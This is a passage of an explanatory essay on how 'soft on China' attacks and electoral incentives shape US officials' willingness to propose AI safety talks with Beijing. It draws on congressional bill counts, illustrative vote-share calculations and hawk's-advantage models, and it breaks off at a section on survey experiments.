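# Electoral incentives and "soft on China" attacks in US politics of technology

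## How toughness on China became a shared position in Congress

A "soft on China" attack in American politics is a public charge that an official or candidate favours, profits from or yields to China. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drew one in April 2026 after he invited AI scientists from the US and China, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, to a discussion at the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised him online for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, called the panel "crazy" in a Fox interview (*McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*) and cited China's history of espionage and intellectual property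 theft. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

Sanders was hosting a form of AI engagement, which here means any contact between Americans and Chinese people intended to reduce risks from AI, from talks among scholars to agreements between presidents. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and talks between private experts Track II. Experts in Track II talks can try out ideas that their governments would not yet put forward, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

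Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of listed technology or require a licence for it. In disputes over AI, they mainly concern the advanced chips that companies use to train and run their models. An official can support both strict chip controls and talks with Beijing about AI safety, and a concession on either can lead to the same accusation of being soft on China.

### Who faces the voters, and when

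All 435 seats in the House of Representatives are up for election every two years, along with about a third of the Senate, whose members serve six-year terms. Most candidates must first win a primary, where a party's voters pick its nominee, and then the general election. Primary voters are fewer and more partisan than general-election voters. In a district that one party always wins, the primary is the only contest a member has to fear, so the dangerous attacks come from the member's own party. In a closely divided district, they can come from either party.

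In 2026, Republican candidates faced different incentives in the primaries and the general election because President Trump was seeking better relations with Beijing. Staying close to Trump could help them avoid trouble with the White House in their primaries, but doing so was risky in November because his approval ratings had dropped, according to *The Big Picture* by the consultancy The Asia Group.

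Trump is in his second term and the Constitution bars him from being elected again, so he cannot lose an election over a deal with China. His party still can, because Republican members of Congress run under the same label and the next Republican nominee will have to defend or disown what Trump signed. Neither Bessent nor Sanders was close to an election when they quarreled in April. Bessent, like other appointed officials, does not face voters, and Sanders, whom Vermont re-elected in 2024, does not face them again until 2030.

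Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). They will control the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027 and lasts two years.

### The turn after 2018

A decade ago, most China bills dealt with trade or human rights. Members raised Tibet or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, often to push back against a president they thought too permissive. The number of bills about China rose sixfold between the 113th Congress and the 116th (2013 to 2021), according to *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Chivvis and Miller (2023). They find that the change began around the time of the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy and the FBI director's warnings about Chinese activity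 in the United States. The surge in bills followed from 2019, and the pandemic sped it up.

More of these bills also got somewhere. Seventeen passed at least one chamber in 2013 and 2014, against sixty-one in the 117th Congress, which ended in January 2023. Some of the main steps:

- The defence act for fiscal 2019 widened the remit of the government committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.
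- The Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act of 2019 and the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 passed almost unanimously. The second bans goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that forced labour played no part.
- The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a $280 billion package, subsidised American chip-making and research.
- In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a measure on American investment that could help China's military.
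- In 2024 Congress attached the law forcing a sale of TikTok to an aid package for Ukraine.

Much of Congress's tougher policy on China goes into the yearly defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Chivvis and Miller found 32 mentions of China in the act for fiscal 2018 and 268 in the act for fiscal 2023. Mentions are a crude measure, because Congress passes the bill every year and members add whatever they want enacted. The drafts for fiscal 2024, for example, had provisions on Chinese films and on Confucius Institutes, the language centres that Beijing sponsors. But Congress also increased funding, authorising $11.5 billion for the Pentagon's main programme to deter China in the Pacific in fiscal 2023, when the Pentagon had asked for $6.1 billion.

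On 10 January 2023, the House voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Democrats cast all 65 votes against it, fearing it would be partisan, but 146 other Democrats voted in favour. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, promised to run it with both parties and to win a "new Cold War", as Harris (2023) reported in *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win*.

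The committee cannot take up legislation, but its members introduce bills under their own names. It also holds hearings, investigates companies and publishes recommendations, including 150 in a single report in December 2023. Its targets included Ford's plan to make batteries in Michigan under licence from the Chinese firm CATL, according to *All Bark and No Bite?*, by the think tank CSIS.

### What the counts measure

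Several groups count China bills, each using different criteria. CSIS covered most of the 118th Congress, and The Asia Group covered the first half of 2025. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank, started with the opening months of 2025. In two later ICAS briefs, both in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, Zhang (2026) covers the rest of 2025 and Zhang and Kim (2026) cover the first half of 2026.

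| Period | Source | What it counts | Total | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to August 2024 | CSIS | Bills with China-related content | At least 576 | 249 with sponsors from both parties |
| January to June 2025 | The Asia Group | China-related bills | 234 | House: 103 Republican, 22 Democratic. Senate: 85 Republican, 24 Democratic |
| January to early August 2025 | ICAS | Bills and resolutions referring to China | 564, of which 247 substantive | – |
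| August to December 2025 | Zhang | Bills and resolutions referring to China | 365 | 337 Republican, 28 Democratic |
| January to June 2026 | Zhang and Kim | "Significant" China-related bills | 67 | – |

Zhang and Kim used a much narrower definition for the 2026 figure, so its low level does not show that Congress lost interest. The two ICAS counts for 2025 are easier to compare. References to China appeared in about 4.5 per cent of everything introduced up to early August and in about 6.8 per cent of everything introduced after that, although a 43-day government shutdown slowed Congress down.

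Republicans wrote most of these bills. Zhang attributes this partly to their control of both chambers and partly to Democrats' focus on the budget fight, so the gap is weak evidence that Democrats are softer on China.

Only five of the 576 China bills that CSIS counted had become law by August 2024, compared with twelve in the 116th Congress. Introducing a bill takes little effort and puts a member's position on record, so the totals are better evidence of the positions members want to be seen holding than of policy. The important measures tend to pass as parts of larger bills. CSIS cites a count of about 200 China provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, and the act for fiscal 2026 included limits on American investment in Chinese technology and on federal purchases from Chinese biotechnology firms.

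Congress held more hearings on China in 2025, and hearings take up members' limited time. The Asia Group counted 56, up 47 per cent on the year before, with 36 in the House, 19 in the Senate and one joint hearing. Six dealt only with AI, and nearly a quarter concerned technology or cybersecurity.

### AI as a race

From the start of this debate, members of Congress treated AI as a contest that one country would win. As early as 2016, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. By January 2026 the phrase was so common that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said at a hearing he worried that members kept repeating it without having a strategy.

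Republicans mostly use the AI race with China to argue for more energy and less regulation. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called winning "imperative" and wanted companies free of "bureaucratic red tape". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke of an "AI arms race" while his committee worked on a bill letting the president waive some environmental rules for critical-mineral refineries. Andy Barr, from the coal state of Kentucky, pointed to the coal-fired power stations China is building and wanted more American coal to run data centres. The argument is obviously useful at home too, because many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that talk of a race might make the centres "more palatable".

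Democrats share the view that America must lead, and they use it to criticize the White House. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that there seemed to be overwhelming agreement on that goal. He was therefore alarmed that the administration had allowed sales of some less advanced AI chips to China and had used export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Concern about chip exports does not strictly follow party lines, and Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used "arms race" language in support of a bill to track where exported chips end up.

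Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the competition is real but told Roll Call that describing it as a race is "used to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits. That seems true of Congress. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties again backed keeping the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The same month, Indiana Republican Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race for our country" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). People can agree with all of this and still have no view on whether the two governments should discuss AI accidents, but talk of a race makes such discussions easier to attack. Bessent used the idea in April, when he wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

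### Where the agreement is thin

Members agree that China is a threat but disagree about what to do, and those who back the same measure sometimes have different goals. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, have both been willing to suspend the trade status that entitles Chinese goods to ordinary tariff rates. Cotton wants to slow China's growth as a step toward "total American victory", while Khanna wants to press China into more balanced trade, partly because he thinks this would calm anti-China feeling in America and lower the risk of conflict.

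They also disagree about investment. In the House, 24 Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act and 187 voted against it. Party leaders had opposed it because of a dispute over another bill, so the vote overstates the opposition, but some Republicans did object to industrial policy as such. "We will not beat China by copying its strategy", said Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi. Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman from North Carolina, resisted further limits on trade and investment with China. The Asia Group noted that in 2025 the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi, stayed out of Republican campaigns against Chinese batteries and electric cars. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, did not join Krishnamoorthi's letters criticising the administration's China policy.

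On diplomacy, members of Congress have more doubts about toughness on China than their recorded votes show. In 2022 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 17 to 5 for a bill to upgrade relations with Taiwan. Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, both said they worried it would provoke Beijing, but neither voted against it. Chivvis and Miller add that many Democrats had not fully set out their views on China, either because they had not formed any or because they feared the political consequences of moderate ones. A few members have also visited China. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took three Republicans and two fellow Democrats to Beijing in October 2023, and the House Democrat Adam Smith led a bipartisan group to China in September 2025.

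By 2026, the widest gap on China was between Congress and the president. Trump visited China in May and returned with a joint Board of Trade and Board of Investment. Members of Congress introduced ten bills on Taiwan in the first half of the year, all before the end of May. Zhang and Kim interpret these bills as insurance in case the president made concessions on Taiwan. The timing fits that interpretation, though ten bills is a small sample.

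The Select Committee now needs renewing, and the new Democratic majority will decide in January 2027. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar argued for keeping it, citing its bipartisan record and the competition over AI. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026) reports that Meeks and others want to fold it into the Foreign Affairs Committee. Khanna, who has replaced Krishnamoorthi as the Select Committee's senior Democrat, has been pressing Trump on a different issue, human rights. He called a separate hearing on it before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026) presented the issue as missing from the president's agenda.

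Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel want Democrats to keep the China Select Committee but change its purpose. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, proposes five themes: domestic renewal, protection from subsidised Chinese exports, human rights, alliances and "a realistic approach to cooperation with China". They argue that nobody can solve problems such as AI, climate change and global health without that cooperation.

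## The view that fear of attack keeps officials from proposing AI cooperation

On this view, most officials who see some use in talking to Beijing about AI keep quiet because they expect opponents to attack them for suggesting it. The main effect of this fear is then to keep proposals from being made, which is why open attacks like the one on Sanders are fairly rare.

Chivvis and Miller give the fullest account of this view. They counted bills, read speeches and the Congressional Record, and talked informally with congressional staff from both parties. They wrote in 2023 that members who preferred a more moderate approach to China were "on the back foot" and worried that opponents would portray moderation "as weakness or as un-American to voters". One staffer told them that toughness on China had become a proxy for how members see America's role in the world. If so, debate over even a narrow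 technical proposal can become an argument about patriotism.

They also say that, as a result, hawks, the politicians known for preferring a hard line, write the proposals, while moderates spend their energy softening them and have little left for developing alternatives. In AI policy, that would mean a lot of argument over how strict chip controls should be and very little drafting of plans for talks.

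In *The New Domestic Politics of U.S.-China Relations* (2023), Evan Medeiros, a former senior director for Asia on the National Security Council staff, draws a similar conclusion from elections and interest groups. He argues that domestic politics in both countries is shrinking "the political space" for managing disagreements and crises. In the United States, part of the reason is that the people who used to defend engagement have gone quiet. The loose coalition of pro-trade moderates from both parties in Congress no longer exists, and a working group on China led by Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, has cut back its activities. In the 1990s, a business coalition of about 1,000 members also supported trade with China. Medeiros found nothing comparable by 2023, so a member of Congress attacked for moderation would have had far fewer allies.

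Neither work is mainly about AI. Jessica Kuntz of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group applies the view to AI most directly in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz 2024), which discusses efforts to build international rules for the technology. She observes that policymakers admit AI is risky, but that the risk of losing to China seems to outweigh every other risk in their minds. Politicians in both parties, she adds, are "wary of being labeled as 'soft on China'". She gives no interviews or cases to support this, so it is best taken as the impression of someone who works in the field.

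Later writers come close to making the same claim. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 that public signals from the two leaders provide "top-cover for practical engagement" (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). The phrase implies that engagement is risky for officials, but Kimmel does not say whether the risk comes from voters, Congress or their own superiors. Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of Biden's China strategy, expect domestic politics, "especially polarization", to keep limiting what any White House can do about China. They also recount that Biden, as a candidate in 2020, responded to hardening public opinion by saying that America needed to "get tough with China".

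### From an idea to silence

The argument begins with the premise that the gain from cooperation is hard for voters to see. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither country can fully deal with the risks of AI alone. Both want advanced systems not to act in ways their makers did not intend. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary, published before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, noted that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. If talks succeed, the benefit is that an accident or a cyberattack never happens. Everyone in both countries benefits a little, but no voter can trace that benefit to a particular member of Congress.

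Officials who propose talks also cannot promise much, because the gain is uncertain. Werbach notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

The attack is much simpler. When Sanders announced his April event, the conservative site The Daily Wire made the accusation in a headline, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. In the article, Stoll said Sanders was working with people "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* described two of the guests as linked to China's science ministry and as supporters of Beijing's preferred approach to governing AI. Both articles focus on whom Sanders associates with. To answer them, he would have had to explain who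 his guests were, what losing control of an AI system means and why Chinese scientists might know something useful about it. He instead said, as quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), that he could not understand how anyone could ignore the warnings of leading AI scientists. That may be a good argument, but it takes longer to make than the accusation. Most readers of these outlets were not going to vote for Sanders anyway, so the articles show how easy the attack is to make but are little evidence of how much political damage it does.

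Other officials then see what happened and draw their own conclusions. Believing that voters would punish the proposal is enough to keep an official silent, whether or not the belief is correct. Opinion surveys of voters therefore don't measure whether officials are afraid of them.

Officials sometimes drop a foreign policy for domestic reasons before anyone has attacked it. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the Biden administration was cautious about opening the American market further to its Asian allies because it judged that the harm at home would outweigh the benefit to the alliances. That decision concerned trade with allies, and the administration was probably more worried about jobs than about looking weak. Still, it is a documented case of the kind of calculation that this view attributes to officials considering AI talks.

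Staff may remove a proposal even earlier. Most China bills that reach a vote pass with little or no debate, which Chivvis and Miller attribute partly to staff negotiating and revising the text beforehand. If a staffer cuts a paragraph on cooperation at that stage, the public never learns of it. Staff also have reasons to be more cautious than the members they work for. Advisers get the blame when their ideas lead to bad headlines, but members get most of the credit when those ideas go well. But this step is largely inference. Neither Chivvis and Miller nor Medeiros names a proposal for AI cooperation that staff removed.

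### Outbidding

Rivals can also push each other toward tougher positions so that neither looks weaker, which political scientists call outbidding. Medeiros's main example is the 2020 presidential race. Trump called the Democrats "soft on China" and said Biden had been weak on China for his "whole career". Biden's campaign mostly responded that Trump was the weak one and that China had manipulated him, rather than defending the Obama administration's record of engagement, which was partly Biden's own. The Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, ran an advertisement making the same charge against Trump. Medeiros sums up the contest as "Who was weaker?", and neither campaign had much reason to explain what engagement was for.

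Politicians also face these attacks from within their own party. In the 2022 Republican primary for a Senate seat in Pennsylvania, Mehmet Oz's advertisements called Dave McCormick "pro-China" because he had worked for a hedge fund that invested there. McCormick answered with an advertisement saying that China had created COVID and should pay for it. Four years later, as a senator, he called Sanders's panel "crazy". In June 2023 Nikki Haley, then running against Trump for the Republican nomination, accused him of "moral weakness in his zeal to befriend President Xi". Chivvis and Miller give another example from the same primary season. When a Fox host asked Marco Rubio, then a senator, whether he would revoke China's normal trade status, he said "absolutely", and Trump and his rival Ron DeSantis took the same position.

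Outbidding affects the fear of attack by changing what counts as soft. Once every serious candidate in a primary supports ending normal trade relations, a candidate who wants to keep them looks conciliatory, and one who wants to add a new dialogue looks even more so. Language about AI has also become more heated, which makes it awkward to propose a working group with China. In an article that Senator Jim Banks's office posted in June 2026, Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" in the contest over AI.

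Fear of attack only partly explains this behaviour. Medeiros stresses that both parties benefit from competition with China. Democrats have used it to win support for industrial policy and to look strong on national security, and Republicans have used it to argue for more defence spending. A politician who takes a tough line may be seeking these gains more than trying to avoid an attack.

Tough campaign positions on China do not always last. Ronald Reagan said in 1980 that he wanted to restore diplomatic ties with Taiwan, and Bill Clinton attacked George H. W. Bush in 1992 for being too close to China's leaders. Medeiros notes that both took a more moderate approach once in office. But Trump promised in 2016 to label China a currency manipulator and impose tariffs, and then did both. Competing to sound tougher on China therefore does not reliably commit the winner to a tough policy, although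 it can keep the case for cooperation out of the campaign.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows why silence could pay even when most voters like the idea of talks. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an official gains B percentage points of vote share by proposing AI talks with China. An opponent uses the proposal in an attack with probability a, and the attack costs the official d points. The last figure is the attack cost, meaning the votes an official would lose if an opponent used the position. The expected effect on the official's vote share is

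B − a·d

With B = 0.1, a = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the result is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The official expects to lose 0.2 percentage points by speaking and nothing by staying silent.

These numbers are compatible with broad support for talks. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 600 favour talks, 300 oppose them and 100 have no view. Most of the 600 choose candidates for other reasons, and only one switches to the official because of the proposal, which is the gain of 0.1 points. If an attack comes, 2 per cent of the 300 opponents, or six people, abandon the official, which is the loss of 0.6 points. The proposal loses votes on average, even though supporters outnumber opponents by two to one, because the issue is more salient to opponents, meaning that it weighs more in their choice of candidate.

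The official breaks even when the probability of an attack equals B/d, which in this case is one in six. At lower probabilities, speaking gains votes. A politician known as a hawk may have a smaller d for the same proposal, and some scholars base a separate argument on this.

Advisers can be stricter than this. If the probability of an attack were 0.1, the official would expect a gain of 0.04 points (0.1 − 0.06). An adviser who gets none of the credit and all of the blame would leave out B and count only the expected loss of 0.06. The adviser might therefore remove a proposal that the official would have been right to make.

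Officials care about more than votes, so the formula needs two more terms. Let k be how much the official values one point of vote share, and V how much the official values getting the proposal onto the agenda, in the same units. The official speaks if V + k(B − a·d) is above zero. With the numbers above, V must be greater than 0.2k.

| Official | k | V | V − 0.2k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
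| Close race, mild interest in talks | 10 | 1 | −1 | Silence |
| Safe seat, mild interest | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Speaks |
| Retiring, mild interest | 0 | 1 | 1 | Speaks |
| Close race, strong belief in talks | 10 | 3 | 1 | Speaks and accepts the loss |

In a safe seat the expected loss of votes is the same, but it hardly matters in the general election to a member who expects to win by 20 points. If the member faces a serious primary challenger, however, k goes up again, and the attack may do more damage among the party's most committed voters. With d at 3 points in the primary and the other numbers unchanged, the expected result is −1.4.

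Retiring members no longer need votes. Some still hope for an appointment or a job with a firm that avoids controversy, so their k would be above zero. But a retiring member who has no such plans and stays silent about AI talks probably does not value the talks much.

The official in the last row knows that the proposal will lose votes and makes it anyway. Sanders may be close to this case, and he has the further advantage of not facing voters until 2030. Chivvis and Miller record that in 2023 he was already warning against hostility towards Beijing and comparing it to the rush into the war on terror after 11 September 2001.

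### What the view predicts

If fear of attack keeps officials from proposing AI cooperation, the people who defend AI talks in public should mostly be those whom an attack would hurt least. Former officials should be more willing to do so than serving ones, and members of Congress in safe seats more willing than those in close races. Testing this requires comparing people with similar opinions, because members in safe seats may also hold different views from other members.

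Some recent cases fit this view. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials argued in July 2026 that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. None of them had to face voters, but former officials also have more time to give interviews and attract less attention when they do.

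If the view is right, House members should also be readier to speak just after an election than just before one, and senators should be readier early in their six-year terms. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat in the House, backed continued dialogue with China on AI. He said that the Chinese Communist Party was no keener than Americans are to see rogue AI agents break into its computers and water utilities (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). The date fits the view, but one remark proves very little, and the incoming Democratic majority was reason enough to talk about the next Congress that week. A proper test would compare how often members proposed talks in the months before and after several elections.

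A third prediction is that officials who want engagement will prefer quiet channels, because secrecy lowers the chance of an attack, even though these channels win them no votes. In the formula, a secret meeting might have B = 0 and a = 0.05, for an expected loss of only 0.03 points. The Biden administration's most important channel to Beijing was much like this. From May 2023 to August 2024, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's senior diplomat Wang Yi five times, in Vienna, Malta, Washington, Bangkok and Beijing. American officials wanted what one of them called a "serious, quiet, and no profile channel", and they chose Sullivan partly because he could travel more discreetly than the secretary of state. Few people in the administration knew about the preparations.

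The Carnegie Endowment study attributes this secrecy to "sensitivities" and does not mention voters. Officials also had good diplomatic reasons for it. The first meeting of senior officials under Biden, in Anchorage in 2021, had gone badly because the two sides played to the public, and conversations about Taiwan are easier in private. The secrecy is consistent with fear of attack, but officials would probably have kept the channel quiet anyway.

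If fear of attack shapes what officials say, those who do speak in public should describe talks in tough language, which makes an attack harder. Treasury Secretary Bessent did this in May 2026, when he announced talks on keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors" and insisted in the same interview that America was "the undisputed leader in the world". Semafor found that even people who saw value in the talks were wary of trusting China. They may have expressed wariness to protect themselves, but they may equally have meant it, since there are good reasons to be wary.

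The most useful test may be how members of Congress respond when the risk of attack suddenly changes. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin AI safety talks. After that, a Republican who attacked such talks was also criticising Trump, and a Democrat who supported them could cite Trump in defence. If fear had been holding members back, more of them should have endorsed talks in the following months, with Republicans changing most. If they had not been interested, the agreement should have made less difference. The test is imperfect because Trump's decision may have changed some members' real opinions as well as their fears.

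### Why silence is hard to interpret

The view's main weakness is that an idea dropped in private leaves no record. A member who wanted AI talks but was afraid to say so looks the same as one who never thought about them. Chivvis and Miller leave both explanations open for the Democrats who had not set out their views on China. They also warn that outspoken members may be overrepresented in their material. They do not say how many staff they interviewed.

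Congressional procedure also hides dissent. Many bills pass by unanimous consent or by a voice vote, which records no names. Chivvis and Miller point out that unanimous consent means only that members agreed to limit debate, not that they all supported the bill. A member with doubts about a China bill can let it pass without having to explain them.

Some officials stay quiet for reasons other than fear of voters. Chivvis and Miller suggest that moderates may hesitate to criticise the consensus because China is one of the last subjects on which the two parties still work together.

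Others doubt that talks would achieve anything, so they would not propose them even if they had no fear of attack. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and Kimmel drew it largely from professional contacts, but the former officials were judging from direct experience. The Carnegie Endowment commentary, which supported putting AI on the summit agenda, also called scepticism about official talks "appropriate".

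Conviction explains some politicians' failure to propose cooperation better than fear does. In spring 2026, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as "the only prominent politician" then calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk, although worry about the technology was growing in both parties. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced legislation to restrict the use of AI in fields such as medicine and banking. But Hawley has also warned for years of a "dark future" in which Chinese warships patrol Hawaiian waters, and the simplest explanation for his not proposing talks with Beijing is that he does not want such talks.

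Politicians can also dissent openly on China. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Taiwan bill of 2022, five senators voted against it: the Republican Rand Paul and the Democrats Brian Schatz, Chris Murphy, Ed Markey and Chris Van Hollen. Schatz said that the bill's more provocative parts might speed up China's preparations for military action. These senators exposed themselves to the charge of weakness, although they were not proposing cooperation, which is harder to defend than restraint.

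To separate fear from lack of interest, a researcher needs to know what people wanted before they fell silent. American companies are the closest example. Many opposed Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, which cost them money. Medeiros found that they lobbied one by one, often in private and mostly for exemptions for their own products, because none "wanted to become a target" of the administration or of conservatives in Congress. Several technology firms opposed the chip export controls of October 2022, but none criticised the Biden administration in public. Fear probably explains these companies' silence, since their preferences are known, although companies fear regulators and politicians more than voters. Similar evidence about officials would have to come from early drafts of bills, internal memos, or interviews with staff who remember what they took out.

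## The view that leaders known as hawks can cooperate where others cannot

Voters are less likely to believe an accusation of softness when its target has a long record of toughness. Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he flew to Beijing as president in 1972, and his opening to Mao's government was a success at home. The saying that "only Nixon could go to China" comes from that visit. Political scientists call the general pattern the hawk's advantage, meaning that a hawk loses less domestic support than a dove (a politician known for preferring compromise with an adversary) for the same conciliatory step.

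For AI, this view implies that a president with a hawkish record can agree to safety talks with Beijing despite political risks that would deter a dove. This could be true even if most officials keep quiet for fear of being called soft on China, because a few hawks may still be free to act.

### What voters learn from who makes the offer

The theory assumes that voters know less than a president about whether AI talks with China are worthwhile. Judging that requires knowing what Chinese laboratories are building, how American intelligence agencies assess that work and how easily either side could cheat. A president has advisers and classified reports on these questions. Voters see only the proposal and the person making it, so they judge the proposal by what they know about the person.

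Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, turned this idea into a formal model. They wanted to explain economic reversals as well as diplomatic ones. In a working paper of the same title, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) mention Carlos Menem, a Peronist who brought market reforms to Argentina, alongside Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt. Their main assumptions are these:

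- Voters disagree about policy, but a change in circumstances moves all of them in the same direction. If a concession becomes more likely to bring peace, even hawkish voters want to concede a little more.
- The party in office can see the circumstances and the voters cannot.
- Each party has a usual position that everyone knows. Struggles inside the party also move its position, and voters cannot see those.
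- Parties care about policy and about holding office.
- The party in office commits itself to a policy before the election. If the challenger wins, it learns the circumstances and then does what it prefers.

When a government proposes conciliation, voters therefore have to judge whether circumstances justify it or the government simply likes conciliation. The second explanation is always plausible for a dove but much less so for a hawk, so when a hawk proposes conciliation, voters conclude that circumstances must have changed.

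A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Put policy towards a rival on a line, with conciliation below zero and confrontation above it. A party's preferred policy is

x = c + s + e

where c is its usual position, s is the shift that circumstances call for and e is the effect of its internal politics. Voters see x and know c. If s and e vary equally around zero, the voters' best guess is that circumstances account for half of the departure from habit:

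estimated s = (x − c) / 2

Suppose the hawkish party usually stands at +2, the dovish party at −2 and the deciding voter at 0. For simplicity, assume each party proposes the policy it prefers and doesn't adjust it to win votes. The voter compares their distance from the proposal with their distance from what the challenger would probably do, which is 2 points whichever party is the challenger.

| Proposal | Party in office | Estimated s, and so the voter's new preference | Distance from the proposal | Election |
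|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Hawkish | −1.5 | 0.5 | Wins |
| −1 | Dovish | +0.5 | 1.5 | Wins |
| −3 | Hawkish | −2.5 | 0.5 | Wins |
| −3 | Dovish | −0.5 | 2.5 | Loses |

Both parties survive taking the small step, but only the hawks survive taking the large one. This matches a main result of the 1995 paper, that moderate policies usually come from the expected party and extreme ones from the other party.

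The example also shows that such reversals are rare because the politicians who could sell a bold deal seldom want one. Hawks at +2 want a policy of −3 only if s and e add up to −5. If each has a standard deviation of 2, the hawks will want a policy of −3 or lower about 4 per cent of the time, and the doves about 36 per cent. Cukierman and Tommasi likewise conclude in the abstract of a 1997 version that reversals are infrequent because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances.

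For AI, how much a hawkish record matters depends largely on how big a step the public thinks a proposal is. Talks between officials about accidents look like a small step, so on this model a dove could propose them and survive politically. A hawkish record should matter much more for an agreement to limit the most advanced systems, which would be a large step.

A hawk's support for cooperation also cannot settle disagreements about values. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. A hawk's support for talks may reassure a voter who doubts that they would reduce the risk of an accident, but it is irrelevant to a voter who thinks it wrong to deal with the Chinese Communist Party at all.

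### Why a moderate hawk moves first

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) gives a central role to the foreign government, which Cukierman and Tommasi leave out of their model. In Schultz's model, two states that distrust each other interact over two periods, and each tries to learn whether the other is willing to cooperate. Voters in one state watch the first period and then choose between a party that is more hawkish on average and one that is more dovish.

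Schultz finds that when trust is low but continued conflict is costly, the leader most likely to begin cooperation is a moderate hawk, meaning someone with moderate preferences from the more hawkish party. Such a leader wants a deal under some conditions and has a party label that reassures voters. Dovish leaders are better at getting the adversary to cooperate in the short run, but mutual cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. One plausible reason is that a hawk who wins the next election may drop a dove's deal, while a dove who inherits a hawk's deal has little reason to drop it.

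An extreme hawk could sell a deal to voters but doesn't want one that the adversary would accept. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models this for arms control. In the model, the most hawkish president gets no treaty because the largest cuts he would tolerate are smaller than the minimum the other side requires. A senator who has spent years calling for total victory over China is therefore not an obvious candidate to start AI talks, even if he might be safe from "soft on China" attacks.

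### An experiment with a president in 2027

History is a poor test of these models because doves may make offers only when they expect the offers to succeed. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, avoided this problem by running a series of survey experiments. One involved China, and Mattes and Weeks (2018) described it in an article for general readers.

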